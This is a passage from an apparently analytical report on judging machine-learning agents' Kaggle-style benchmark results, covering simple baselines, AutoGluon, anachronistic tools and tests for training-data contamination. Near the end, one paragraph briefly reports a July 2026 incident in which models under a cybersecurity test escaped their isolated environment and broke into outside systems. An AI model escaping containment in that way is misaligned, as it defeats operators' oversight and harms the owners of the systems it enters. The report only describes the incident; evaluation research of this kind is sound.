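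The concession matters for the main result. Agent K's designers compared it with 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions, using a rating system similar to the one used in chess. Agent K's rating of 1694 was higher than about 82% of theirs and slightly above the median for Kaggle Masters, the rank below Grandmaster. The competitions began between 2011 and 2025, so many of these people had competed with much older tools. The designers adjust their medal count for this, but they report no adjusted rating.

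### Is using current tools the skill being tested?

One reply is that engineers are expected to use current tools, so a benchmark should reward an agent for choosing the right library and using it well, just as Kaggle rewarded entrants who learned XGBoost early.

There is good evidence that access to tools is not enough to do well. In 2024, GPT-4o could use current packages but won medals in less than a tenth of its attempts. Agent K's designers also tested TabPFN's second version, from 2025, inside their own automated pipeline. The best variant reached a median of about the 30th percentile among human entrants, compared with about the 70th for Agent K on the same kind of task. TabPFN accepts at most 10,000 training rows, so the researchers had to cut down larger datasets, which may have lowered its scores. Results also vary among people with the same tools. In *Dogs vs Cats*, one member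 of the fast.ai course was stuck at around the top 24% with the same teaching materials that others used to rank higher.

The reply holds for claims about absolute ability. An agent that scores 0.055 on Redux has built a classifier of that quality from a written description and a folder of photographs, and the age of its tools does not make the classifier worse. The reply also holds for comparisons between agents that had the same tools.

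An agent's rank among past entrants does not show how its skill compares with theirs. If an agent with BERT beats 95% of the field in a 2017 text competition, it may be a better engineer than those entrants, or it may have won only because they did not have BERT. Nobody knows how they would have ranked against it with the same model.

Anthony Goldbloom, Kaggle's co-founder, has partly defended old rankings. In an interview with Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, he said that entrants in early competitions had extracted all the signal from the data. He guessed that today's best competitors would reach the same results faster but not improve on them. This is plausible for tables of numbers, where the columns limit what anyone can predict, but less convincing for images and text, because a pretrained network brings in information from outside the dataset. If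 the same result now takes less time, an old medal is also easier for an agent to win within its 24 hours.

### Running the agent with the tools of the time

The direct test is to give the agent only the tools that existed when the competition ended. A designer would run the same agent many times in two environments, one current and one dated, and compare the medal rates:

tool effect = medal rate with current tools − medal rate with dated tools.

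To build the dated environment, the designer installs the last version of each package released before the deadline. The Python Package Index records when each version was released, so a script can do most of this. The designer must also remove newer pretrained networks and block internet access so the agent can't download them. Both environments should use the same hardware, but old neural-network libraries often don't run on new GPUs, so both may have to use an older GPU or none.

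An agent may write worse code for a 2015 version of a library because most of the code it learned from uses later versions. Its medal rate would then fall partly because of unfamiliarity, and the test would overstate the effect of the newer tools. A third environment, with current versions of the old libraries but none of the later inventions, could separate the two causes. The test could also understate that effect, because removing packages does not remove what the model learned in training. An agent can still use training methods that researchers discovered after the deadline. It could even write out BERT's design from memory, though it could not repeat BERT's pretraining on one GPU in a day.

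In the closest published test found so far, Agent K's designers recounted its medals without rerunning the agent. For image and text tasks, they checked which networks and which version of the pretrained weights each submission used, and discarded any submission that relied on a network or weights newer than the competition's deadline. For tabular tasks, they counted only competitions later than the boosted-tree libraries the agent used. Of Agent K's 29 medals, 19 remained: seven for images, six for text and six for tables.

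The loss of ten medals, about a third of the total, suggests that newer models matter but do not explain most of Agent K's success. Its true loss without them could be smaller or larger. With only old models, the agent might have found other solutions and won back some of the ten. But the remaining 19 medals still benefited from a modern language model's knowledge and from a GPU that many of the original entrants could not have had.

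## Running simple baselines before crediting the agent

Agent K's designers discounted medals that relied on newer tools, but a recount like theirs does not show how much the agent added to the tools it had. A more direct test is to run a simple baseline, meaning a solution that needs no insight into the task, such as one call to a standard library on the raw data. If the baseline also wins a medal, the agent's medal shows little more than that it can read a description, load the data and produce a valid file.

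### Three baselines for each competition

For a competition whose data is a table, a designer can run three baselines, with the same code every time:

1. **The sample submission.** Kaggle supplies this file to show entrants the format. It often gives every row the same prediction, so its score marks the floor.
2. **A boosted-tree model with default settings.** XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all work for this.
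3. **An automated library.** The designer gives it the raw table and a time limit no longer than the agent's.

The designer grades each baseline's submission file with the benchmark's own program and counts the teams on the private leaderboard that scored better. In a competition with 2,000 teams, a baseline that 150 teams beat would place 151st and win bronze. If the sample submission wins a medal, something is wrong with the test set or the grading.

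Some sample files are not constant. As their floor, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, use a "trivial predictor", which may always predict the most common class or the average value in the training data. A designer can use such a predictor when the sample file is unsuitable.

If a benchmark uses a reconstructed test set, its designer should also submit the same baseline to Kaggle, which still scores late submissions to many finished competitions. If the baseline's score would earn a medal on the new test set but not on Kaggle's, the new test set is probably easier.

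Images and text need other baselines. Rosebrock's recipe can serve for images, and logistic regression on counts of words and characters for text.

### Measuring headroom

A rank shows how many teams did better than the baseline, but not by how much. Headroom measures the remaining distance as a share of the whole distance from the floor to the best known score:

headroom = (best score − baseline score) / (best score − sample submission's score).

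Where lower scores are better, both differences change sign and the ratio keeps its meaning.

Santander Customer Satisfaction, a 2016 competition about finding a bank's unhappy customers, makes a good example. Its metric was AUC, on which a constant prediction scores 0.5. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, reran this and nine other competitions and had Kaggle score the results. XGBoost with default settings scored 0.8239, and their best solution scored 0.8292, above practically every entrant. The headroom is

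(0.8292 − 0.8239) / (0.8292 − 0.5) = 0.0053 / 0.3292 = 1.6%.

The default model covered more than 98% of the distance but beat only 47% of entrants. About 2,700 of the roughly 5,100 teams scored between 0.8239 and 0.8292. A high rank in this competition therefore reflects a very small gain in accuracy.

The next table repeats the calculation for the five competitions in the study that were scored by AUC. The percentage in brackets is the share of entrants that each default model beat.

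| Competition | Ended | Best score in the study | Headroom over default XGBoost | Headroom over default CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Employee Access | 2013 | 0.9194 | 10.5% (55%) | 4.5% (91%) |
| Homesite Quote Conversion | 2016 | 0.9692 | 2.0% (32%) | 0.3% (94%) |
| Santander Customer Satisfaction | 2016 | 0.8292 | 1.6% (47%) | 1.6% (47%) |
| Santander Customer Transaction | 2019 | 0.9202 | 7.4% (34%) | 5.6% (43%) |
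| IEEE Fraud Detection | 2019 | 0.9352 | 8.3% (31%) | 5.3% (52%) |

Each of the best scores beat at least 99% of entrants, but some winners may have scored higher, so the true headroom could be slightly larger. The two competitions from 2016 have the least headroom. The oldest competition has the most headroom over XGBoost, so there is no simple trend with age across these five.

Recent tasks can also have little headroom. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers of 2024 to 2026 and had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each. Each script had 30 minutes to run on a CPU alone and could not use pretrained models. They measured "simple baseline strength", which equals one minus headroom if the published model's score counts as the best. The median was 95.5%, which leaves a headroom of 4.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published model. However,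 a published model may be far from the best possible, and most of the task files Claude received included the score to match. A benchmark for agents also needs baselines that no agent wrote, because otherwise it compares one agent with another.

Once the headroom is known, a designer can report how much of it the agent closed:

share closed = (agent's score − baseline score) / (best score − baseline score).

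Measuring how much of the gap between default XGBoost and the best score an agent closes gives it no credit for only calling XGBoost with default settings. On Santander Customer Satisfaction, an agent that scored 0.8271 would have closed 60% of that gap.

### How AutoGluon works

*AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) introduced AutoGluon, the best-documented automated baseline on Kaggle. One function call trains it on a raw table. It detects each column's data type, converts text and dates to numbers, and treats missing categorical values as a separate category. It then trains several kinds of model, including random forests, LightGBM, CatBoost and a neural network. AutoGluon mainly combines many models through bagging and stacking, whereas most earlier libraries searched for the best model and settings.

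When AutoGluon bags a model, it splits the training rows at random into *k* equal parts and trains *k* copies of the model, each leaving out a different part. With five parts, each copy trains on 80% of the rows and predicts the labels of the other 20%, so every training row gets a prediction from a copy that wasn't trained on it. For new rows, AutoGluon averages the copies' predictions, which evens out some of their errors.

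Stacking turns these predictions into extra columns for a second layer of models. If a row has the original columns *x*, and *M* first-layer models make the predictions p₁ to p_M for it, every second-layer model receives

z = (x, p₁, p₂, …, p_M).

The second layer can learn, for instance, that the neural network is more reliable for one kind of customer and CatBoost for another. Each row's predictions have to come from copies that were not trained on that row, because a model looks too accurate on its own training rows and the second layer would give it too much weight. AutoGluon then takes a weighted average of the second layer's outputs. When time allows, it repeats the bagging with new random splits.

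Erickson and colleagues measured what each part of the library contributes by removing parts one after another on 39 datasets that were not in their Kaggle test. They rescaled the error on each dataset so that the best version scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The average rescaled error was 0.17 for the full library, 0.22 without repeated bagging, 0.52 when they also removed stacking, and 0.72 when they removed bagging altogether.

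AutoGluon uses stacking, a method that Kaggle entrants had already used for years. The AutoGluon paper cites the winning solution to the 2015 Otto Group Product Classification Challenge as an example of stacking's success in competitions. AutoGluon's designers later tested it on Otto. They did not tune its default settings on the test datasets, but they already knew that the general approach worked on Otto.

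### The Kaggle results of 2020

Erickson and colleagues ran AutoGluon on 11 Kaggle competitions. For each one, they used the same function call and gave AutoGluon the raw training table, the metric and four hours on a machine with 96 virtual CPUs. Kaggle's server scored the predictions on the hidden test labels, so reconstructed test sets can't explain the results.

In Otto, where entrants sorted products into categories, AutoGluon placed 42nd of 3,505 teams, and it rose to 23rd with 24 hours of training. In the insurance competition BNP Paribas Cardif Claims Management (2016), it placed 39th of 2,920. All three results would earn silver medals, which went to 18th through 175th place in Otto and 16th through 146th in BNP Paribas.

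AutoGluon beat 98.6% of the teams in BNP Paribas, while none of the five other automated systems in the experiment beat more than 46%. A poor result from one library therefore doesn't show that a competition is hard for automated methods.

The silver medals were also exceptions. In the paper's headline average, AutoGluon beat 70% of teams, well short of the 90% needed for a bronze medal in competitions of this size. That average covers only the seven competitions that every system finished. AutoGluon finished all 11, and its average across them is 59% because it did poorly on the other four.

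Even these 11 competitions favoured automation. The researchers included four partly because Google's automated service had produced strong results on them. They left out competitions that depended on time, special knowledge or joining several files with no obvious way to do it. One of these, New York City taxi fares, is now an MLE-bench task.

### Older and newer competitions

The appendix to the AutoGluon paper lists a result for each competition, so we can compare results on older and newer competitions. The table below adds results from Tschalzev and colleagues, who ran AutoGluon for ten hours and CatBoost with default settings. Each figure is the percentage of entrants beaten, and 90% or more earns at least a bronze medal.

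| Competition | Year | AutoGluon, 2020 study | AutoGluon, 2024 study | Default CatBoost, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Employee Access | 2013 | – | 62% | 91% |
| Otto | 2015 | 99% | 99.6% | 80% |
| Walmart Trip Type | 2016 | 38% | – | – |
| Homesite Quote Conversion | 2016 | – | 99% | 94% |
| BNP Paribas | 2016 | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Santander Customer Satisfaction | 2016 | 82% | 92% | 47% |
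| Allstate Claims Severity | 2017 | 71% | – | – |
| Mercedes-Benz Manufacturing | 2017 | 17% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Porto Seguro Safe Driver | 2017 | 46% | 56% | 52% |
| Santander Value Prediction | 2018 | 42% | 79% | 89% |
| Santander Customer Transaction | 2019 | 41% | 50% | 43% |
| IEEE Fraud Detection | 2019 | 32% | 21% | 52% |

The table leaves out House Prices, the eleventh competition in the 2020 paper, because it was still running and many entrants had exploited its public scores. The exact deadlines in the 2024 study move Porto Seguro from 2018 to 2017 and Santander Value Prediction from 2019 to 2018. The years for Walmart and Allstate come from the 2020 paper and may also be a year late, but both are older competitions either way.

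In the 2020 study, AutoGluon beat an average of 65% of entrants in the seven older competitions and 38% in the three newer ones. It won medals in two of the older competitions and none of the newer ones. In the 2024 study, AutoGluon and default CatBoost each won medals in four of the seven competitions that ended before 2018, and neither won any in the three newer ones.

These results all point the same way, but they are weak evidence about the effect of age. If the 2020 results were assigned at random to the ten competitions, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear about 11% of the time. The 2024 study mostly reuses the same competitions, so it doesn't independently confirm the pattern. Two of the three newer competitions also came from one sponsor, Santander. Results vary greatly among the older competitions too, and in one of them, Porto Seguro, no baseline in the table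 came close to a medal.

The 2024 baselines also had some help from the researchers. For Mercedes-Benz, they supplied the row number as a column because top ranks were impossible without it. For Santander Value Prediction, a leak had revealed the answers for some test rows, and the researchers added those rows to the training data, as the best entrants had done.

A rank from a single run can also be unstable. When Erickson and colleagues increased AutoGluon's time on Santander Customer Satisfaction from four hours to eight, the share of teams it beat fell from 82% to 40%, because so many scores were close together. A designer should run each baseline several times and publish the spread.

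### What separates a baseline from a top rank

Tschalzev and colleagues wanted to know what the best entrants did beyond training a default model. For each of their ten competitions, they took one high-ranking solution and separated how it prepared the data from which model it used. They then trained seven kinds of model on three versions of the data.

The standard version involved only routine steps, such as filling in missing numbers. The second added the expert's features, which are new columns computed from the original ones, such as the number of times a category occurs, combinations of two categories, and the average of one column within each group of another. The third also used the test rows, without their labels, to compute such features. The researchers call this test-time adaptation. It was common on Kaggle because entrants in upload competitions had the whole test table from the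 start.

With thorough tuning, XGBoost beat an average of 68% of entrants on the standard data, 90% with the expert's features, and 97% when test rows were also included where the expert had used them. CatBoost averaged 79%, 89% and 97% under the same three conditions. Without tuning, on the standard data, XGBoost averaged only 43% (calculated from the study's detailed results) and CatBoost 74%.

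In a regression across all 546 results, the expert's features added about 20 percentage points, thorough tuning 12 or 13, and test-time adaptation another 8. Replacing CatBoost with the best of the seven models added less than half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that only tries many models on the raw columns is therefore unlikely to gain much over a good baseline, and useful new columns are better evidence of insight.

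In the BNP Paribas competition, XGBoost beat 40% of entrants with its usual treatment of categories. It beat 99% after the researchers replaced each category with the average label of its training rows, a method called target encoding. CatBoost does something similar automatically, but it appeared more than a year after the competition closed, so entrants in 2016 had to know about this step. An agent today gets it by choosing CatBoost. The library also reached top ranks in Homesite and Mercedes-Benz, where entrants had needed a lot of manual work.

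In Santander Customer Transaction Prediction, the decisive step was much harder to find. The winning team recorded whether each number in the 200-column table occurred elsewhere in the data, including the test rows. Using the expert's features, default XGBoost beat 31% of entrants when the features left out the test data and 98.5% when they included it. AutoGluon rose from 53% to 99%. None of the baselines found this step on its own, so an agent that found it without help would deserve credit.

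According to Tschalzev and colleagues, top performance still required human effort in six of the ten competitions, including Porto Seguro and Santander Customer Satisfaction. Some older competitions therefore still leave room for an agent to improve results.

The study also placed the baselines on the leaderboards from earlier days in each competition. AutoGluon's result in Otto would have led for at least the first two weeks, and it still beat more than 99% of entrants at the end. In Porto Seguro, AutoGluon would have beaten 97% of entrants on the first day but only about 55% by the deadline. An agent's final rank therefore depends partly on how much the human entrants improved after their first attempts. Where entrants shared their solutions widely, many finished with nearly the same score, so a slightly lower score could mean a rank hundreds of places lower.

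### Baselines have become stronger

AutoGluon has improved since 2020, and it now has strong competition from pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing such systems, which now covers 51 datasets. It rates them on a scale like the one for chess players. If one system's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

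1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists ratings of 1490 for AutoGluon 1.3 and 1668 for AutoGluon 1.5, each with four hours of training. The newer version should therefore win about 74% of comparisons with the older one, so the version number is an important detail to report with an AutoGluon baseline score.

The pretrained models reach similar accuracy much faster. In one comparison in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the default model was rated 1638 and AutoGluon 1.5 was rated 1641, but the model needed about 5 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, while AutoGluon needed 347. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes another model that, without tuning, beat AutoGluon 1.5 in 57% of comparisons, although AutoGluon had the better average rank because it had fewer bad results. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the next TabPFN had reached a rating of 1866 by September 2026. These datasets have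 no human leaderboard, so the ratings can't be converted into medals.

An agent's apparent skill depends on the baseline it is compared with. Fu and colleagues gave a coding agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash six hours per dataset and let it train almost any kind of model. The agent was rated 1469, well above a tuned XGBoost at 1360 and about level with AutoGluon 1.3. TabFM, a pretrained model from Google, reached 1785 on the raw tables without an agent. By the formula above, TabFM should beat the agent's solutions about 86% of the time.

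The researchers then tested TabFM on data that agents had prepared from MLE-bench's eight tabular competitions, all from 2018 or later. The table compares TabFM's results on the raw data with its results on data an agent running Claude Opus 5 had prepared.

| Competition | Metric | TabFM alone | TabFM with agent | Agent's medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.9612 | 0.9626 | Gold |
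| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | 1 − AUC | 0.0518 | 0.0018 | Bronze |
| Transparent conductors | Logarithmic error | 0.0574 | 0.0444 | Gold |
| Taxi fares | Error in dollars | 4.57 | 4.00 | None |
| Ventilator pressure | Absolute error | 3.78 | 0.36 | None |
| Molecular properties | Log of absolute error | 1.19 | −1.55 | None |
| Smartphone location | Error in metres | Failed | 4.33 | None |
| Volcanic eruptions | Absolute error | Failed | 97,355 | Gold |

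Medals do not closely match the size of the agent's improvements. In the December 2021 competition, the agent won gold but improved accuracy by only 0.0014. On ventilator pressure, it reduced the error by 90% but won no medal. If a benchmark reported only medals, readers would credit the agent for the first result and miss the second.

The agent's greatest apparent success was in the volcano competition, where its final error was about a ninth of the best previous agent's. The main table lists only ID numbers for the seismic recordings, so TabFM alone could not make a prediction, and the agent had to extract information from thousands of recordings. But its first script, which computed simple summaries of the recordings, already had a cross-validation error of about 339,000, compared with the previous agent's 920,000 on the test set. When such a simple method does so well, the test set should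 be checked before the agent is credited. Submitting the first script and the final version to Kaggle would show whether the original test set was harder.

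## Checking whether the model has already seen the competition

Santander Customer Transaction Prediction ended in 2019 and its winning method is public, so the language model inside an agent may have seen that method during training. If an agent notices the repeated values in the data, which none of the simple baselines did, it may be recalling the solution rather than finding the pattern itself. If so, its medal is poor evidence of how it would handle a new problem.

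A score is contaminated when it is higher because the model met the task, its data or its solutions before the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that earlier exposure counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the ability the score is claimed to show. For example, an engineer who has learned from many competitions that boosted trees work well on tabular data is using a skill, but one who remembers the trick for a particular table hasn't shown an ability to find such tricks.

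### The channels of contamination

Information about a finished competition can reach an agent in at least six ways.

| Channel | What the agent gains | Effect of the competition's age |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised data or labels | Some of the test answers | Older datasets have had more time to spread, but popularity probably matters more |
| Public winning code | A working solution | Grows as people repost and adapt the code |
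| Remembered strategy | The decisive idea | Grows as tutorials and later entrants repeat it |
| Pretrained checkpoints | A network that has already trained on the test examples | Can grow as people upload more checkpoints |
| Web search and knowledge bases | Solutions found during the test | Small, because search also finds solutions newer than the model |
| Training on Kaggle tasks | Practice on the same task or similar ones | Grows as more training collections include the task |

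Memorised data, winning code and remembered strategies all come from the model's training data, so the training cutoff (the date after which developers added nothing to that data) matters more than the competition's age. A model from 2026 may have read about a competition from 2022 as well as one from 2015. Older competitions have had more time to gather copies and tutorials, but a lot is already public when a competition closes. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks published before the deadlines of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, an average of 173 discussions and 210 notebooks per competition. Most winners had not yet explained their methods by then.

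Older competitions have one clear disadvantage because every current model's training cutoff falls years after 2017. A designer therefore cannot rule out prior exposure by choosing a model trained before the competitions took place.

### Memorised data and labels

MLE-bench hides its test labels from the agent, but all of them have been public at some time, either in Kaggle's training data or in test labels that the organisers released. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and point out that a private test set prevents only one, direct exposure to the test items. A benchmark made from public labels, such as MLE-bench, does not have this protection.

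Language models can memorise parts of Kaggle datasets. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the base model of GPT-4 (the version before it was trained to follow instructions) the first few rows of the table from Kaggle's Titanic competition, and it reproduced several more word for word. Titanic is not one of MLE-bench's 75 tasks, and the result does not show that any model has memorised the benchmark's test labels.

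*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt and Nori, 2024) offers a set of tests for this kind of memory. The simplest check whether a model can give a table's column names and typical values. Others check whether it reproduces the statistical relationships between columns, and four test directly for memorised data. Bordt and Nori found that language models had been trained on many popular tables. In an intermediate case, a model reproduced a table's statistics but not its rows. Good predictions on such a table may not come from memorised answers, even though the table was in the model's training data.

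Failing a recall test doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the data either. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports a version of the Titanic test, in which a model sees the first rows of a table and must continue it. All six open-weight models scored zero. On iris, a classic table of flower measurements, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and Llama-8B only 5. The paper calls word-for-word recall a coarse and unreliable measure of contamination, partly because there is no rule for how many correct rows should count as a warning.

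Many researchers skip these tests. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examines five papers on language models for tables and finds no contamination analysis in any of them, although all five use public datasets. One of these papers evaluates its model on 169 Kaggle datasets.

Memorised rows are less useful to a Kaggle agent than to a language model that predicts the answers itself, because MLE-bench requires the agent to train a separate model. Enforcing that rule takes human effort, since the log-checking tool flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written directly by the agent, and human reviewers found that every one was a false alarm. An agent that remembers which column gives away the answer can still build a model around that column without breaking the rule.

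### Testing whether familiar competitions are easier

Chan and colleagues ran three tests for contamination from public solutions. The first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, they defined

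familiarity = (1/T) Σ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the average probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They calculated this for each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually winners' explanations of their methods, and took the average. They then compared it with the agent's score, rescaled between the sample submission's score and the gold threshold. They found no correlation.

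If GPT-4o had relied heavily on these posts, it should have done better on the competitions most familiar to it. But the test could miss a real effect for several reasons. A model gives predictable writing high probabilities even if that writing was not in its training data. Well-known competitions may also be harder, which could cancel out the help from familiarity. If all 75 competitions were fairly familiar to the model, comparing them with each other would reveal little. And a model can learn a winning strategy from a blog post or a code repository that the researchers did not measure.

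### Rewriting the descriptions

For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to make them harder to recognise. They removed the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text that was not strictly necessary. They then ran GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold ten times on each task. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions.

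The two results are almost identical, but both are uncertain. Their margins of error are 1.0 and 0.6 points. If these are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.0² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.2 points.

The 95% interval for the true change then runs from a fall of about 2.4 points to a rise of about 2.2. A fall of 2.4 points would mean that more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals depended on recognising the competition. The test therefore rules out heavy dependence but not moderate dependence.

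The rewriting also left many clues. The paper prints both versions for Predicting Molecular Properties. The new version omits the host, four universities and prizes named in the original, but keeps file names such as "magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv", the target column "scalar_coupling_constant", and the same ID numbers in the sample submission. A model that had read notebooks for this competition could recognise it from these names, because the notebooks load the same files.

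Column names may be an especially important clue. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* cites research that found contamination effects on datasets with meaningful column names or categories. A stricter version of the test would rename files and columns, change the IDs, and shuffle the rows if their order has no meaning.

### Looking for copied code

The third test looked for copied code with Dolos, a program that teachers use to detect plagiarism. Dolos replaces the names of variables and functions with general symbols, so renaming them does not hide a copy. It then splits each file into overlapping sequences of 23 symbols and calculates what share of them two files have in common. None of the medal-winning submissions exceeded the benchmark's 60% limit on similarity to a leading notebook.

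This is good evidence that the agents did not paste in whole notebooks. It is weaker evidence against partial copying, since an agent could take 40% of its code from one notebook and 40% from another and still pass. The comparison also leaves out solutions that winners published on other sites. An agent could also avoid detection by writing the same method with a different library.

Remembered strategy is the hardest thing for all three tests to detect. Suppose an agent knows from its training that repeated values matter in the Santander competition. It could write its own code to count them, and that code might not resemble any public notebook. A rewritten description would still mention a table of 200 numeric columns, which might be enough for the agent to recall the idea. The familiarity test could detect this knowledge, but only if the model was much more familiar with some competitions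 than with others and their difficulty did not hide the benefit.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out subtler effects. Their conclusion that contamination had a minimal effect on GPT-4o's results is reasonable for copied code and for heavy reliance on a competition's name, but it is still unclear whether contamination affected the model's strategy.

### Why GPT-4o's results do not clear later models

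GPT-4o was a weak agent by present standards. With AIDE, it failed to produce a valid submission in 45% of its attempts. Having memorized the winning idea helps little if a model often cannot write a working program, but a stronger model may turn even a partly memorized idea into good code. Contamination could therefore have a larger effect on a better agent, even if both models were trained on the same pages.

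OpenAI released MLE-bench's code in October 2024, so the training data of later models may include the benchmark itself. Models from other developers may also have memorised different material. Chan and colleagues tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 but gave up because its programming interface kept blocking answers as "recitation", a label for output that closely matches existing text. Code that appears in thousands of programs may have triggered these blocks, but they are still a reason not to assume that every model would have passed the tests as GPT-4o did.

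*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) warns more frankly that the model used in a newer system, AgentGA, may have read the tasks, recipes for useful columns, discussions of leaks or complete solutions. AgentGA launches many agents in succession and lets later ones inspect the work of earlier ones. On 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, it beat an average of 71% of entrants, compared with 58% for AIDE with the same model. The paper advises readers to treat the scores as the system's performance with whatever public knowledge the model brings.

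Using the same model in both systems makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the problem, because, as Tan and colleagues note, two systems can make different use of the same knowledge. AgentGA ran about 205 scored experiments per competition, while AIDE had 20 steps. An agent that runs more experiments has more chances to try something it remembers.

Results from Bike Sharing Demand, a competition that ended in 2015, show how difficult it is to tell whether a model remembered its strategy. AgentGA beat 93% of entrants and AIDE beat 92%, while AutoGluon, which uses no language model, beat only 9%. The first version of AgentGA's solution already predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals and used columns based on the hour. The model could have remembered both ideas from public notebooks, but a good engineer could also have worked them out, since the metric compares logarithms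 and the data describes hourly demand. The same model beat only 11% of entrants when it worked as a single agent, so memory alone did not guarantee success.

### Repeating the rewriting test

Anyone who wants to apply the 2024 finding to a newer model should repeat the test on that model. It needs many attempts. If an agent wins medals at a rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard error of its medal rate is about

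√(p(1 − p) / n).

With three attempts at each of the 75 tasks, or 225 in total, a 70% medal rate has a standard error of 3.1 points. A comparison of two such rates can reliably detect only a change of about 8.5 points or more. Ten attempts per task would lower that minimum to about 4.6 points. These figures are slightly too high because both versions use the same tasks, which removes some of the variation.

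A stricter rewriting creates another difficulty. A column called "temperature" tells an engineer something useful, so replacing the name with "x7" could lower the score of an agent that has memorised nothing. The designer can estimate this loss by making the same changes to recent competitions, which began after the model's training cutoff:

contamination effect = (drop on older tasks) − (drop on recent tasks).

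If renaming lowers the medal rate by 12 points on older tasks and 5 points on recent ones, the estimated effect of prior exposure is 7 points. This estimate is fair only if the two groups contain similar kinds of data and depend equally on meaningful names. It also misses strategies that a model recalls from a problem's structure, because renaming leaves the structure unchanged.

### Checkpoints that have trained on the test set

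A pretrained checkpoint, a file that holds a network's learned weights, can contaminate a result even if the language model has memorized nothing about the competition. Reconstructed test sets make this more likely. Dog Breed Identification, for example, supplied 10,222 labelled photographs for training and a separate test set. An entrant could legitimately train a network on all the labelled photographs and publish it. MLE-bench later moved about a tenth of those photographs into its new test set, so an agent that downloads the entrant's network gets a model already trained on the test photographs and their labels.

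Li and colleagues tried to limit this risk when they tested CoMind, an agent that learns from the Kaggle community. They let it read code and discussions posted before each competition's deadline but restricted its use of public datasets, because those datasets or related checkpoints might include the new test examples. Under these limits, CoMind used OpenAI's o4-mini and won medals on 36% of the 75 tasks.

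The date limit gives CoMind roughly the same community material that the original entrants had, which makes the comparison with them fairer in that respect. But it cannot remove what o4-mini learned from winners' explanations published after the deadline. CoMind's result also measures how well it uses other people's work, so it should not be compared directly with the result of an agent that had to start from the description alone.

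To check for contaminated checkpoints, a designer can record every file the agent downloads and find out what data each network was trained on. Where Kaggle still accepts late submissions, the designer can also compare the finished solution's scores on Kaggle's original test set and the benchmark's new one. A network that has already trained on the new test examples should do much better on them than on Kaggle's. Such a gap is a reason to inspect the checkpoint, but it doesn't prove a leak, because it could have other causes, such as an easier split.

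### Search and knowledge bases

An agent with web access can look up the winning solution during the test, even if the competition is newer than its model. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that several published agents search for solutions to similar tasks, with no reported restriction on finding solutions to the task they are attempting. Other agents use knowledge bases, collections of advice that their developers assembled beforehand, often from competition sites. Papers about these agents usually do not report whether the developers left out the test competitions.

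Some developers exclude test competitions by name. Jin and colleagues use the first two AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes on Kaggle to show why this is not enough. According to its description, the second competition builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first competition's winning solution. If the first competition were the test, a filter that excluded only that competition by name would still let the winning code through.

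An agent that remembers its own earlier work can have the same problem. If it solves a later edition of a competition first and stores what it learned, it may use ideas from the earlier edition's winners when it attempts that earlier edition. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend tracking which competitions could have influenced others. They report that the MLE-bench leaderboard paused new submissions partly because of concerns about fairness.

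A large gain from a knowledge base does not prove that the knowledge base leaked the answer. Jin and colleagues prepared advice from 148 competitions for a benchmark designed to keep the test competitions' own solutions out of that advice. The tested agent had no web search, and the researchers blocked 1,985 web address patterns linked to the test tasks while preparing the advice. The advice still raised the agent's average score on 12 tasks from 0.30 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best results in the main runs.

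Properly filtered advice can help agents a great deal, which is good news for developers of knowledge bases. But if strategic advice from other competitions can more than double an agent's normalised score, advice from the test competition itself could also have a large effect, even if the agent copies no code.

Blocking network access removes the most obvious way for a model to find the answers, but files inside the test environment may still contain them. In rare cases, the barrier can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached the answers. The test's operators had deliberately relaxed some safety settings, so the incident does not show how often such escapes happen.

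### Kaggle tasks as training data

Developers now also use finished competitions to train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a program that collects Kaggle competitions with their data and leaderboards. An agent turns each competition into a task in the style of MLE-bench, with a hidden test set. Other language models then solve the tasks, receiving their scores between attempts, and the developers train their own models on records of this work. They deliberately match the file layout and working method to those of MLE-bench, which they later use to evaluate the models.

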